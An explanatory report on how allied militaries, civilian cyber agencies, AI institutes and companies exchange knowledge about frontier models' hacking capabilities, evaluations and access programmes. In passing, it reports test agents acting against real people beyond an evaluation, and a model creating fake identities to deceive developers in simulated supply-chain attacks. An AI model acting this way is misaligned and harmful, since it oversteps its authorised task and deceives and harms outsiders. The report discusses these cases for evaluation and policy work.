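# How allied militaries and civilian agencies cooperate on the cyber uses of frontier AI

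## Background: cyber operations, frontier models and the bodies involved

Allied governments have cooperated for decades on spying through computer networks and protecting their own. In 2026 that cooperation extended to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can find flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, which makes them useful to both attackers and defenders. Governments want to learn from their allies what the models can do, which adversaries are using them and what flaws the models have found. Much of this information is secret, some belongs to private companies, and a good deal would help an attacker.

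### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes a simple example. OpenBSD is an operating system known for tight security, and firewalls run on it. For 27 years, its code contained a mistake that let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the mistake, the company told OpenBSD's maintainers, and they corrected the code.

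The mistake was the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability, here a program that connects to the machine in the way that crashes it. The corrected code is a patch, which protects only the machines it is installed on. Publishing a patch also carries a risk, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new, work out what was wrong and look for machines that still run the old version.

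A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's own developers do not know about. Outsiders who find one usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means telling the developers privately and staying quiet until a patch is ready. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes such a case involving Google's Chrome browser. A model built by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, found two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. One let an attacker tamper with memory, and the other let an attacker escape the walled-off area meant to contain such tampering. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and told Google, which issued a fix. Serious break-ins often require a chain of several flaws, and either of these alone would have given an attacker only part of what was needed.

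### Espionage, attack and defence

A state that breaks into another party's network and copies information is conducting espionage, ideally while leaving the system running normally so that nobody notices. If it disrupts, damages or alters something there, it is conducting an offensive cyber operation. Defensive cyber operations protect systems that the defender owns or that the owner has invited it to protect. Ukraine's national incident response team, for example, handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems, energy and telecommunications, according to OpenAI, which offered the Ukrainian government its defensive tools in September 2026.

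Spies and saboteurs break in by the same routes and differ in what they do once inside, so a power company that discovers an intruder often cannot tell which kind it is. Defenders use the same techniques with permission. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) gives the ordinary example of researchers who try to break into a server to see how much an attacker could do with a given flaw. This is called penetration testing, and a team that does it is a red team. When someone asks an AI model for help with a break-in, the model has no easy way to check whether the owner agreed to it. The companies' ordinary models therefore refuse many such requests, including honest ones.

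### What frontier models changed in 2026

Automated tools have searched for software flaws for many years, largely by feeding a program vast numbers of odd inputs and waiting for it to crash, but they miss a lot. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, in a line of code that testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. A frontier model works more like a skilled person. It reads the code, works out where the programmer's assumptions might fail, and tests for the flaw on a running copy of the program. If it can write a working exploit, the flaw is real, which spares human experts much of the work of sorting true findings from false ones. Mythos Preview found nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in April, and wrote many of the exploits, without human steering.

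By June the organisations with access to the model had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In November OpenAI announced that researchers using a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Shao reported that the total was more than five times what a July study had achieved with an earlier model. In June Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them. Much of that work falls on maintainers who were already short of time.

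Besides finding a flaw, an intruder has to get in, gain higher privileges, move to other machines and find what it came for. Until recently, each step called for an experienced person. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, conclude that models now perform operations that only skilled operators could handle before, and do so faster and at greater scale. They expect unskilled attackers to benefit from technical help they lack, and sophisticated attackers to benefit from running many AI agents (models that take actions by themselves) at once with little supervision. Anthropic documented an attack along these lines in November 2025. The CSIS researchers also mention reports that Mythos could breach the US government's most sensitive classified systems within hours.

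Defenders also have less time to react. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until 2024, told a conference in October 2026 that intruders in 2018 took hours to spread from the first machine they entered. By 2025 the average was 29 minutes (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). The figures come from the security company CrowdStrike and do not by themselves show how much of the change is due to AI.

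Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, believes that defenders hold a temporary advantage because adversaries have not yet made full use of the models. Nobody knows how long this advantage will last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. CSIS reports that most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from having such models, if it does not have them already.

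### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview. Instead, on 7 April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected defenders access to its strongest cyber-capable models so that they can fix important software before attackers have comparable models. Its launch partners were mostly large American technology firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries, which improved the programme's coverage of power, water, health care and communications. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project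 Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In October Anthropic folded Glasswing into a larger scheme with three tiers, whose rules appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access is for work such as analysing malicious software, and both individuals and organisations may apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised break-ins, including government red teams. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with at most 25 users per organisation. Glasswing's members are moving to this tier, and Anthropic reviews every application for it in collaboration with the US government. An allied agency that wants the fullest access therefore needs the goodwill of both the US government and Anthropic. The government had already exercised its control over access in June, when it issued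 an export order telling Anthropic to suspend all access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

OpenAI announced its rival programme, Daybreak, on 11 May 2026, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. It admits verified defenders from the public and private sectors, and since August it has had two levels. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with looser safeguards for tasks such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specifically to find flaws and build exploits. In August, OpenAI tested its models on a set of advanced requests of the sort a penetration tester might make. The specialised model carried out 95 per cent of them, and the general one, with Blue access, carried out 2 per cent.

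Applicants to Daybreak go through identity checks and sign legal attestations, and OpenAI monitors what they do. By September the programme had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement organisations, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published in November, describes an arrangement that gives NATO's core institutions access to the company's cybersecurity models as well. Google has a similar programme, Fairwind, for its own frontier model.

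### The bodies involved

Five kinds of institution hold the knowledge that allies might exchange. Signals intelligence agencies intercept communications and enter foreign networks to collect secrets. The United States has the National Security Agency (NSA), its largest spy agency, and Britain has GCHQ. The NSA is reorganising partly around AI. Otto cites a Washington Post report that it is creating five new organisations, including one for AI and another for cybersecurity.

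Military cyber commands conduct offensive operations and defend the armed forces' own networks. US Cyber Command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027 (Matishak 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

Civilian cyber agencies look after everyone else by issuing warnings and advice and helping victims of attacks. The United States has the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Britain has the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and ENISA supports European Union members. Their warnings are often public. In November 2026, for instance, Britain's cyber chief predicted in NCSC's *Cyber chief* that there would be AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years.

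AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced models. They are new to security work and know more about the models than about the adversaries who might use them. The remaining bodies are the AI companies, which build the models and choose most of the users. They may see an attack in progress in their own records before any government knows of it.

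States join the military and civilian sides of this work in different ways. In the United States, the NSA and Cyber Command have shared a chief since 2010, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd to both posts in March 2026 by 71 votes to 29, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and he took them up on 20 March, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). The two organisations still act under different legal powers. The NSA operates under intelligence authorities and Cyber Command operates as a combatant command, according to SOFREP, a military news site.

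Rudd defended having one person lead both Cyber Command and the NSA in his written testimony to the Senate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CYBERCOM Nominee Cautions Against Creating Cyber Force, Splitting Off NSA*. Supporters usually argue that one leader can quickly decide whether to keep listening inside a foreign network or to disrupt it and lose the source. Critics doubt that one person can weigh both interests fairly. CISA is separate from both organizations and is part of the Department of Homeland Security.

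Britain, Canada and Australia keep their civilian cyber centres inside their signals intelligence agencies. Britain's NCSC, which tells hospitals and businesses how to protect themselves, is part of GCHQ. GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence jointly run the National Cyber Force, which conducts offensive operations. Germany and France keep their civilian agencies outside signals intelligence. The German Federal Office for Information Security answers to the interior ministry and France's ANSSI works under the prime minister, while both countries' military cyber commands belong to the armed forces.

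A civilian agency inside a spy service can draw on secret intelligence when it writes a warning, but a firm that reports a flaw to the NCSC is reporting it to a part of GCHQ, which might use the flaw in its own operations. A separate agency is easier to trust with a flaw but may know less about who is exploiting it. These differences also complicate dealings between allies. CISA's natural partner in London is the NCSC, which is part of the NSA's natural partner, GCHQ. The German office that needs the same warning is outside the intelligence services and may be unable to see the evidence behind it.

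Suppose an agency in one of these countries uses a frontier model to find an unpatched flaw in software that all the allies run. Telling the allies lets them protect themselves, but it also makes the flaw available to every partner's offensive operators and may reveal how the agency found it or which foreign network it hoped to enter. If the finding comes through a company's programme, a contract can also restrict who is told. Quartz (2026) reported that Glasswing's rules at first limited what members could share with outsiders, and that Anthropic loosened them in May 2026 amid pressure from lawmakers. One of them, the congressman Josh Gottheimer, had written to the company that nobody "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Governments impose much older restrictions on one another, and they have to decide case by case which still make sense. What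 can these bodies usefully tell one another about the cyber uses of frontier models, and what holds them back?

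## What an assessment is, and how allies test models together

An official who promises an ally "our assessment" of AI and cyber security may mean any of five documents. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. A threat assessment is an agency's judgement of what adversaries can do and are likely to do. The other three are a report of a particular vulnerability, a report of an incident, and an estimate of what the official's own side could do to a foreign network. Governments publish many capability evaluations, but they have good reason to withhold estimates of their own offensive strength even from close allies. A government can therefore truthfully say that it shares its assessments while withholding most of what an ally wants to know.

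### One flaw in five documents

A real discovery by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helps show how these documents differ. In an OpenAI evaluation of how well the model could turn recently disclosed flaws into exploits, it also found two zero-days on its own, SecurityWeek reported. Suppose one of them was in software that ministries across an alliance use. The history of the flaw that follows is invented.

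OpenAI's account of the test is a capability evaluation, which AI institutes and private laboratories also write. These evaluations record what the model attempted, how often it succeeded and what that cost. A reader learns how good the tester's methods are but little else about the tester, because the document needs no secret sources and names no victims. Institutes can therefore publish most of their results. They often keep the test questions private, since a model trained on the questions can score well without having the skill. They would also leave out the details of a zero-day until the software's developer had fixed it.

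Those details belong in a vulnerability report, which the finder sends to the software's developer. The report gives where the fault is in the code and the steps that trigger it, so until a patch is released, it is as useful to an attacker as to the developer. Someone who collected many reports from one finder could also work out which software the finder studies and how. A government agency that finds a flaw may skip coordinated disclosure, keep the flaw secret and use it.

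An intelligence agency would want to know who else knows about the flaw. Suppose it intercepts messages showing that a foreign service is preparing to exploit the flaw. Its threat assessment might mention this in only one sentence, but an ally who reads that sentence can infer that the agency is listening to the foreign service. If the sentence leaks, the service will change how it communicates. Agencies therefore share conclusions more readily than evidence, usually on condition that the recipient passes nothing on without their consent (originator control). The NCSC's public prediction of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years is one such conclusion.

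If the foreign service then breaks into a ministry, the ministry or its national cyber agency writes an incident report describing how the intruder got in, how long it stayed and what it took. Technical traces, such as the internet addresses the intruder used, are fairly easy to share. The rest of the report is harder to share because the victim has to describe its own defences and admit what it missed.

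In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote an incident report on one of its own cyber evaluations. It had given AI agents internet access for the evaluation, and in a small number of runs they used it to act against real people outside the test. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls with the NCSC's help. By 1 October it could resume most testing, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). Other institutes can learn from the mistake only because AISI admitted it.

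A military cyber command might have kept the same flaw for its own operations. Its estimate of offensive strength would list the flaw as a way into a particular network, with a judgement of how reliably it works and how long it will stay usable. Anyone who reads the estimate learns the command's targets and methods. A leak would also make the estimate worthless, because the target would patch its machines. Allies are less likely to see this estimate than any of the other four documents.

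Capability evaluations provide some evidence on these more secret questions. Institutes often test models with the safeguards switched off, which is how a government with special access might use them. A published score for an American model is therefore a rough guide to the tools that American operators could have, and a score for a Chinese model is useful for a threat assessment. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for assessing both American and adversary systems, according to its parent body, the US standards institute NIST. A score cannot show whether anyone is using the model for attacks, against whom, or with what success, so an ally needs intelligence to find that out.

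### What AISI found at the frontier

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, mainly with capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text, called the flag. Each task tests one skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, where the model has to carry out a whole attack in which each step depends on the ones before.

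AISI published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

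The range was easier to attack than most real networks. The model started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, and it faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial machinery.

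OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts. It averaged 71.4 per cent on the hardest capture-the-flag tasks, according to Digital Today, and took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete one that might take a human expert about 12 hours. AISI put Mythos Preview's score at 68.6 per cent, a few points below the figure it had published weeks earlier. AISI also thinks that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, The Decoder reported. If so, allies cannot track this skill by watching only the models that companies train for security work.

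In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By then, at least one model had finished each of AISI's existing ranges. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planted route for the model to find.

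AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models solved the range in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

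The test took five months of work, but it distinguished the two strongest models only by speed and cost, not by whether they succeeded. Few governments can afford to build such ranges, which is a practical reason for allies to pool their efforts.

In September AISI published a different kind of test, which measured what a model does without being told to. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), researchers put the model in a simulated world and asked it only to complete a cyber evaluation. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Among other things, it created fake identities and used them to deceive software developers. An ally that plans to run such a model needs to know this as well as how skilled the model is.

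### Different numbers for the same model

Chinese companies release many of their strongest models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Nobody can withdraw such a model afterwards or monitor its users, and users can often remove its safeguards. Allied governments therefore want to know how long open models take to match the best closed ones at hacking, since that is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

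The two institutes reached different results on how far the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that it matched Claude Opus 4.5 on single-skill tasks, which Anthropic had released five months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of only about two months.

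Much of the difference comes from the calculation. CAISI borrows a method from school testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a one-half chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises towards certainty as its ability increases. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), plotted each model's ability against its release date, and measured the time between the American and Chinese trend lines. It gave equal weight to five fields, including cyber, so the eight months are a lag in general ability. AISI looked only at cyber tasks, found closed models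 with similar scores, and counted the months between the release dates.

The testers also gave the models different resources. CAISI's cyber benchmark has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges and allows one million weighted tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes, with the count adjusted by type). AISI used 70 tasks of mixed difficulty and allowed five attempts at each, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On CAISI's benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32 per cent (estimated from a subset of the tasks), Opus 4.6 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 per cent.

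Three assessments of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, reached different results, but they measured different things and can all be right. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI agreed for single-skill tasks, but on its ranges the model only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the private testing company Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of long attacks, on which Opus 4.6 and two other American models did better. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 had comparable technical skill on short tasks but struggled to sustain a long chain of steps. A minister who saw only one of these assessments could misjudge how urgent the problem is.

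AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with either of the Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run the DeepSeek model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Whether the extra attempts make up for the model's weakness depends on the target, because 70 noisy failures would alert a careful defender but might go unnoticed at a small firm.

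A model's score also depends on how old the test tasks are. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of exploit writing, and 39 per cent on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. An ally that received only the first score would think the model had mastered exploit writing.

### What became of the US–UK agreement

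The obvious remedy is for institutes to test a model together. Britain and the United States agreed to do so in 2024, when their technology and commerce secretaries signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two institutes would exchange information about models' capabilities and risks, develop a common approach to testing and explore staff exchanges. They also intended to jointly test at least one publicly accessible model. Both were then called AI Safety Institutes but have since dropped "safety" from their names.

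The cooperation continued after the institutes were renamed and the governments changed. On 23 July 2026 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It came a week after the model's release and four days before the company's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so defenders had a first estimate of the model's cyber capabilities before anyone could download it. AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not mention the 2024 memorandum, but it is largely the kind of work the memorandum set out.

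The institutes used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks concern flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

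Because of the way the company hosted the model, the institutes could run only a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They reported a wide margin of error for that reason. Even so, a reader gets one set of figures, produced under the same conditions for every model in it, with both governments behind it. The Last Ones makes a similar comparison possible across several months:

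| Model | Release or test | Result on The Last Ones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | 16 of 32 steps on average | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | announced April 2026 | 22 steps on average, complete in 3 of 10 attempts | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | released April 2026 | complete in 2 of 10 attempts | Digital Today |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | results May 2026 | complete in 6 of 10 attempts | Shah |
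| GLM-5.2 | released June 2026 | 11 steps on average | AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | released July 2026 | 17 steps on average, complete in 1 of 10 attempts | AISI and CAISI |

### The Network

A wider group of allies works together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States initiated the Network, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Unlike the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, it includes members such as Kenya and Singapore but not New Zealand. None of its published work requires a security clearance.

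The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed its name and focus. The new name omits the word "safety" (Hersey and Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*). The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presented the change as a response to the pace of AI development and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. Since then the Network has concentrated on how to measure what AI systems can do. It leaves each member to decide what counts as dangerous and what to do about it.

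The Network's members have different reasons for taking part. After the San Diego meeting, Britain's AI minister spoke of building trust so that people would adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) was blunter about American aims, which include reflecting American values, countering authoritarian influence and advocating for US interests. A narrow technical mandate makes it easier for governments with different aims to stay in one group. But it also leaves the Network with no obvious way to address whether a given model makes an attack on an ally's systems more likely, which may be the question that ally cares about most.

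### The third joint exercise

The Network's members have run joint tests since the group was founded, first in San Francisco in November 2024 and then in Paris in February 2025. They published the results of the third exercise on 17 July 2025, when they met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The full report, which concerns AI agents, followed in January 2026. Singapore led one of its two parts, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the other, on cyber security.

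*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, one for every member of the Network except the United States. The testers still ran one of the cyber benchmarks with software written by the US agency CAISI. Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The testers wanted to find out which of their choices change the result. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the main focus was on improving methods, not ranking models. It therefore refers to the two openly available models only as Model E and Model F. The testers ran both models on two public sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 professional-level tasks).

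The testers agreed on a common set-up, with ten attempts at every task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Then they changed one thing at a time. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. They also doubled the token limit, reworded the instructions and took away single tools. They fitted a statistical model to all the results to separate the effect of each change.

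The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else. With the standard instructions, and at a temperature of 1.0, the success rates were:

| | Intercode | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Model E | 67.5% | 10.5% |
| Model F | 56.5% | 8.2% |

Neither new instructions nor the removal of a single tool made a significant difference to success rates. When the testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the models found simple workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line. But they worked much less efficiently, which success rates alone would not show. On Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens without the Python tool, and Model F used 120 times as many.

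Doubling the token limit also brought Model E almost no extra successes, because it tended to repeat plans that had already failed. It had used up its allowance in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, whereas Model F more often gave up early. Seah and colleagues warn that a low limit could still hide the abilities of stronger models. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, forty times the limit in the exercise, and expected it to keep improving with more.

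Individual results depended heavily on luck. Of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model E solved 39 (49 per cent) in some attempts but not in others, and Model F had mixed results on 45 (57 per cent). A tester can report either the average success rate or the share of tasks that the model solves at least once. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. The average is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether an AI tool will work on a given attempt, while the second measure is more useful for judging the threat from attackers, who can often keep trying and need to succeed only once.

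Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than the models, and testers would notice these faults only by reading the records of the attempts. One puzzle directed the models to a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. In another task, the models could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. A more capable model could have worked around many of them, but Seah and colleagues accept that the faults may have lowered the scores.

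The report's detailed analysis shows that higher temperatures hurt Model E and left Model F largely unaffected, but its list of key findings swaps the two models. AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, contains the same error. The detailed figures support the analysis, with Model E's average score on Intercode falling by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures. An ally that had only the summary, and so couldn't check it against the full report, would have adjusted the wrong model.

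### Sharing methods as well as scores

If two allied institutes had tested Model E separately, one with Intercode and the other with Cybench, the first would have reported a success rate of about 68 per cent and the second about 11 per cent. Neither would have made a mistake or hidden anything, but their ministers might have drawn opposite conclusions about the model, and each might have suspected the other's institute of incompetence or political motives. To interpret a foreign score, an ally needs to know which tasks the tester used, how many attempts and tokens it allowed, whether the model's safeguards were on, how it counted a success and whether anyone checked the failures.

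The Network has started to turn this into common practice. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* said members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, report their methods so that others can repeat it, and state the uncertainty of their results. The first full guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to keep evaluations comparable in the settings used to run a model and the criteria used to score it.

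The third exercise is weaker evidence of how far allied institutes differ than the separate evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The participants agreed on a baseline in advance, so they measured the effect of changing a setting, not how far apart institutes would be if each worked alone. The exercise also covered only two models, and the margins of error were wide.

The exercise's figures are almost no guide to the danger from AI today. The two models failed about nine in ten attempts on Cybench, but less than a year after the first results were published, Mythos Preview was succeeding on nearly three-quarters of AISI's expert-level tasks. A setting that made no difference to a weak model could matter a good deal to one that can work for hours on a single attack. The puzzles were public, had no defenders and did not resemble the systems of any particular ministry or power company.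 The participants also did not ask whether any adversary used the models. The exercise did give allies practice in testing together without requiring any of them to reveal a secret.

That becomes harder as the tests get closer to real attacks. An ally needs the tasks to repeat another institute's evaluation exactly, but a good set of hacking tasks could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. Canada's institute argued in a paper for the Seoul meeting that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material such as cyber datasets. AISI calls this "selective disclosure". Under this rule, most allies could check how an institute tested a model but could not repeat the test. Britain and the United States went further with Kimi K3, running private as well as public tests together.

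## Offensive and defensive use: where the line falls

Officials who want closer cooperation often propose that allies share whatever helps with defense and withhold whatever helps with attack. That works only if the two can be told apart. Governments and companies have tried to distinguish them by the tool, the user's intent, and whose system the user acts on and with what consent.

### Drawing the line by tool

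Export controls are the most developed attempt to separate offensive tools from defensive ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including most of NATO, to control exports of weapons and of civilian goods with military uses. In 2013 its members added rules on "intrusion software", which roughly means programs that evade a computer's monitoring or defeat its protections and then take data or run an outsider's instructions. The rules restricted the systems for creating, delivering and commanding such programs, and the technical knowledge needed to develop them, but not the programs themselves.

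Security researchers protested because the restriction on technical knowledge covered their ordinary work. In 2017 the members exempted knowledge exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. The disclosure exemption applies when the information goes to whoever is responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, and the purpose is to get it fixed. A researcher in Munich therefore doesn't need a licence to explain an exploit to a software company in California so that it can fix the flaw, but might need one to explain it to an allied cyber command that wants to use it.

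Controls on software "specially designed" for a restricted purpose fit frontier models badly, because these models are general-purpose. Yet some of them are very good at hacking, and Just Security points out that the capabilities Mythos Preview uses to exploit flaws also let it discover and patch them. A rule that classified each tool as offensive or defensive would have to either exempt models that are very good at hacking or restrict every good coding assistant.

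### Drawing the line by intent

AI companies mostly separate offensive from defensive use by deciding who gets access. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) ties access to who the user is, what the work is for and how many others it protects. This works tolerably well for a hospital or a bank, which has no lawful reason to break into anyone else's network, but less well for a state. An analyst at GCHQ may find a flaw intending to report it, and a committee may decide a week later to keep it for spying.

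Intent does help with one hard case, in which a model exploits a flaw to prove that it is real. This is an attack if judged by the tool alone, but software maintainers ask for such proof. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a "reproducer", a way to trigger the fault on demand, and describes working exploits as extremely helpful. It also advises anyone whose AI tool cannot produce a reproducer to doubt the report. A ban on writing exploits would deprive maintainers of that proof.

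A model can act on the wrong machines even when its operators mean well. In the incident AISI reported in August, its test agents acted against real people, though nobody at AISI intended this. An ally whose citizens were affected would be unlikely to call that defence.

### Drawing the line by system and consent

A third test is whose system the operator touches and whether the owner has agreed, regardless of tools or motives. The definitions of offensive and defensive operations already rest on this test. Using a model to exploit a flaw in the tester's own copy of the software is defensive, but running the same exploit against a stranger's live server without permission is not, even if the tester only wants to check whether it works.

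The test is harder to accept when a defender enters a server the attacker is using. A company that traces its stolen files to a machine abroad and deletes them is conducting an offensive operation, because the machine isn't its own. This holds even though the company owns the files and its motive is defensive. Attackers often work from rented or hijacked servers, and this one might belong to a clinic in an allied country. Deleting files there could damage the clinic's records, destroy evidence or alert an attacker whom the ally's intelligence service was watching.

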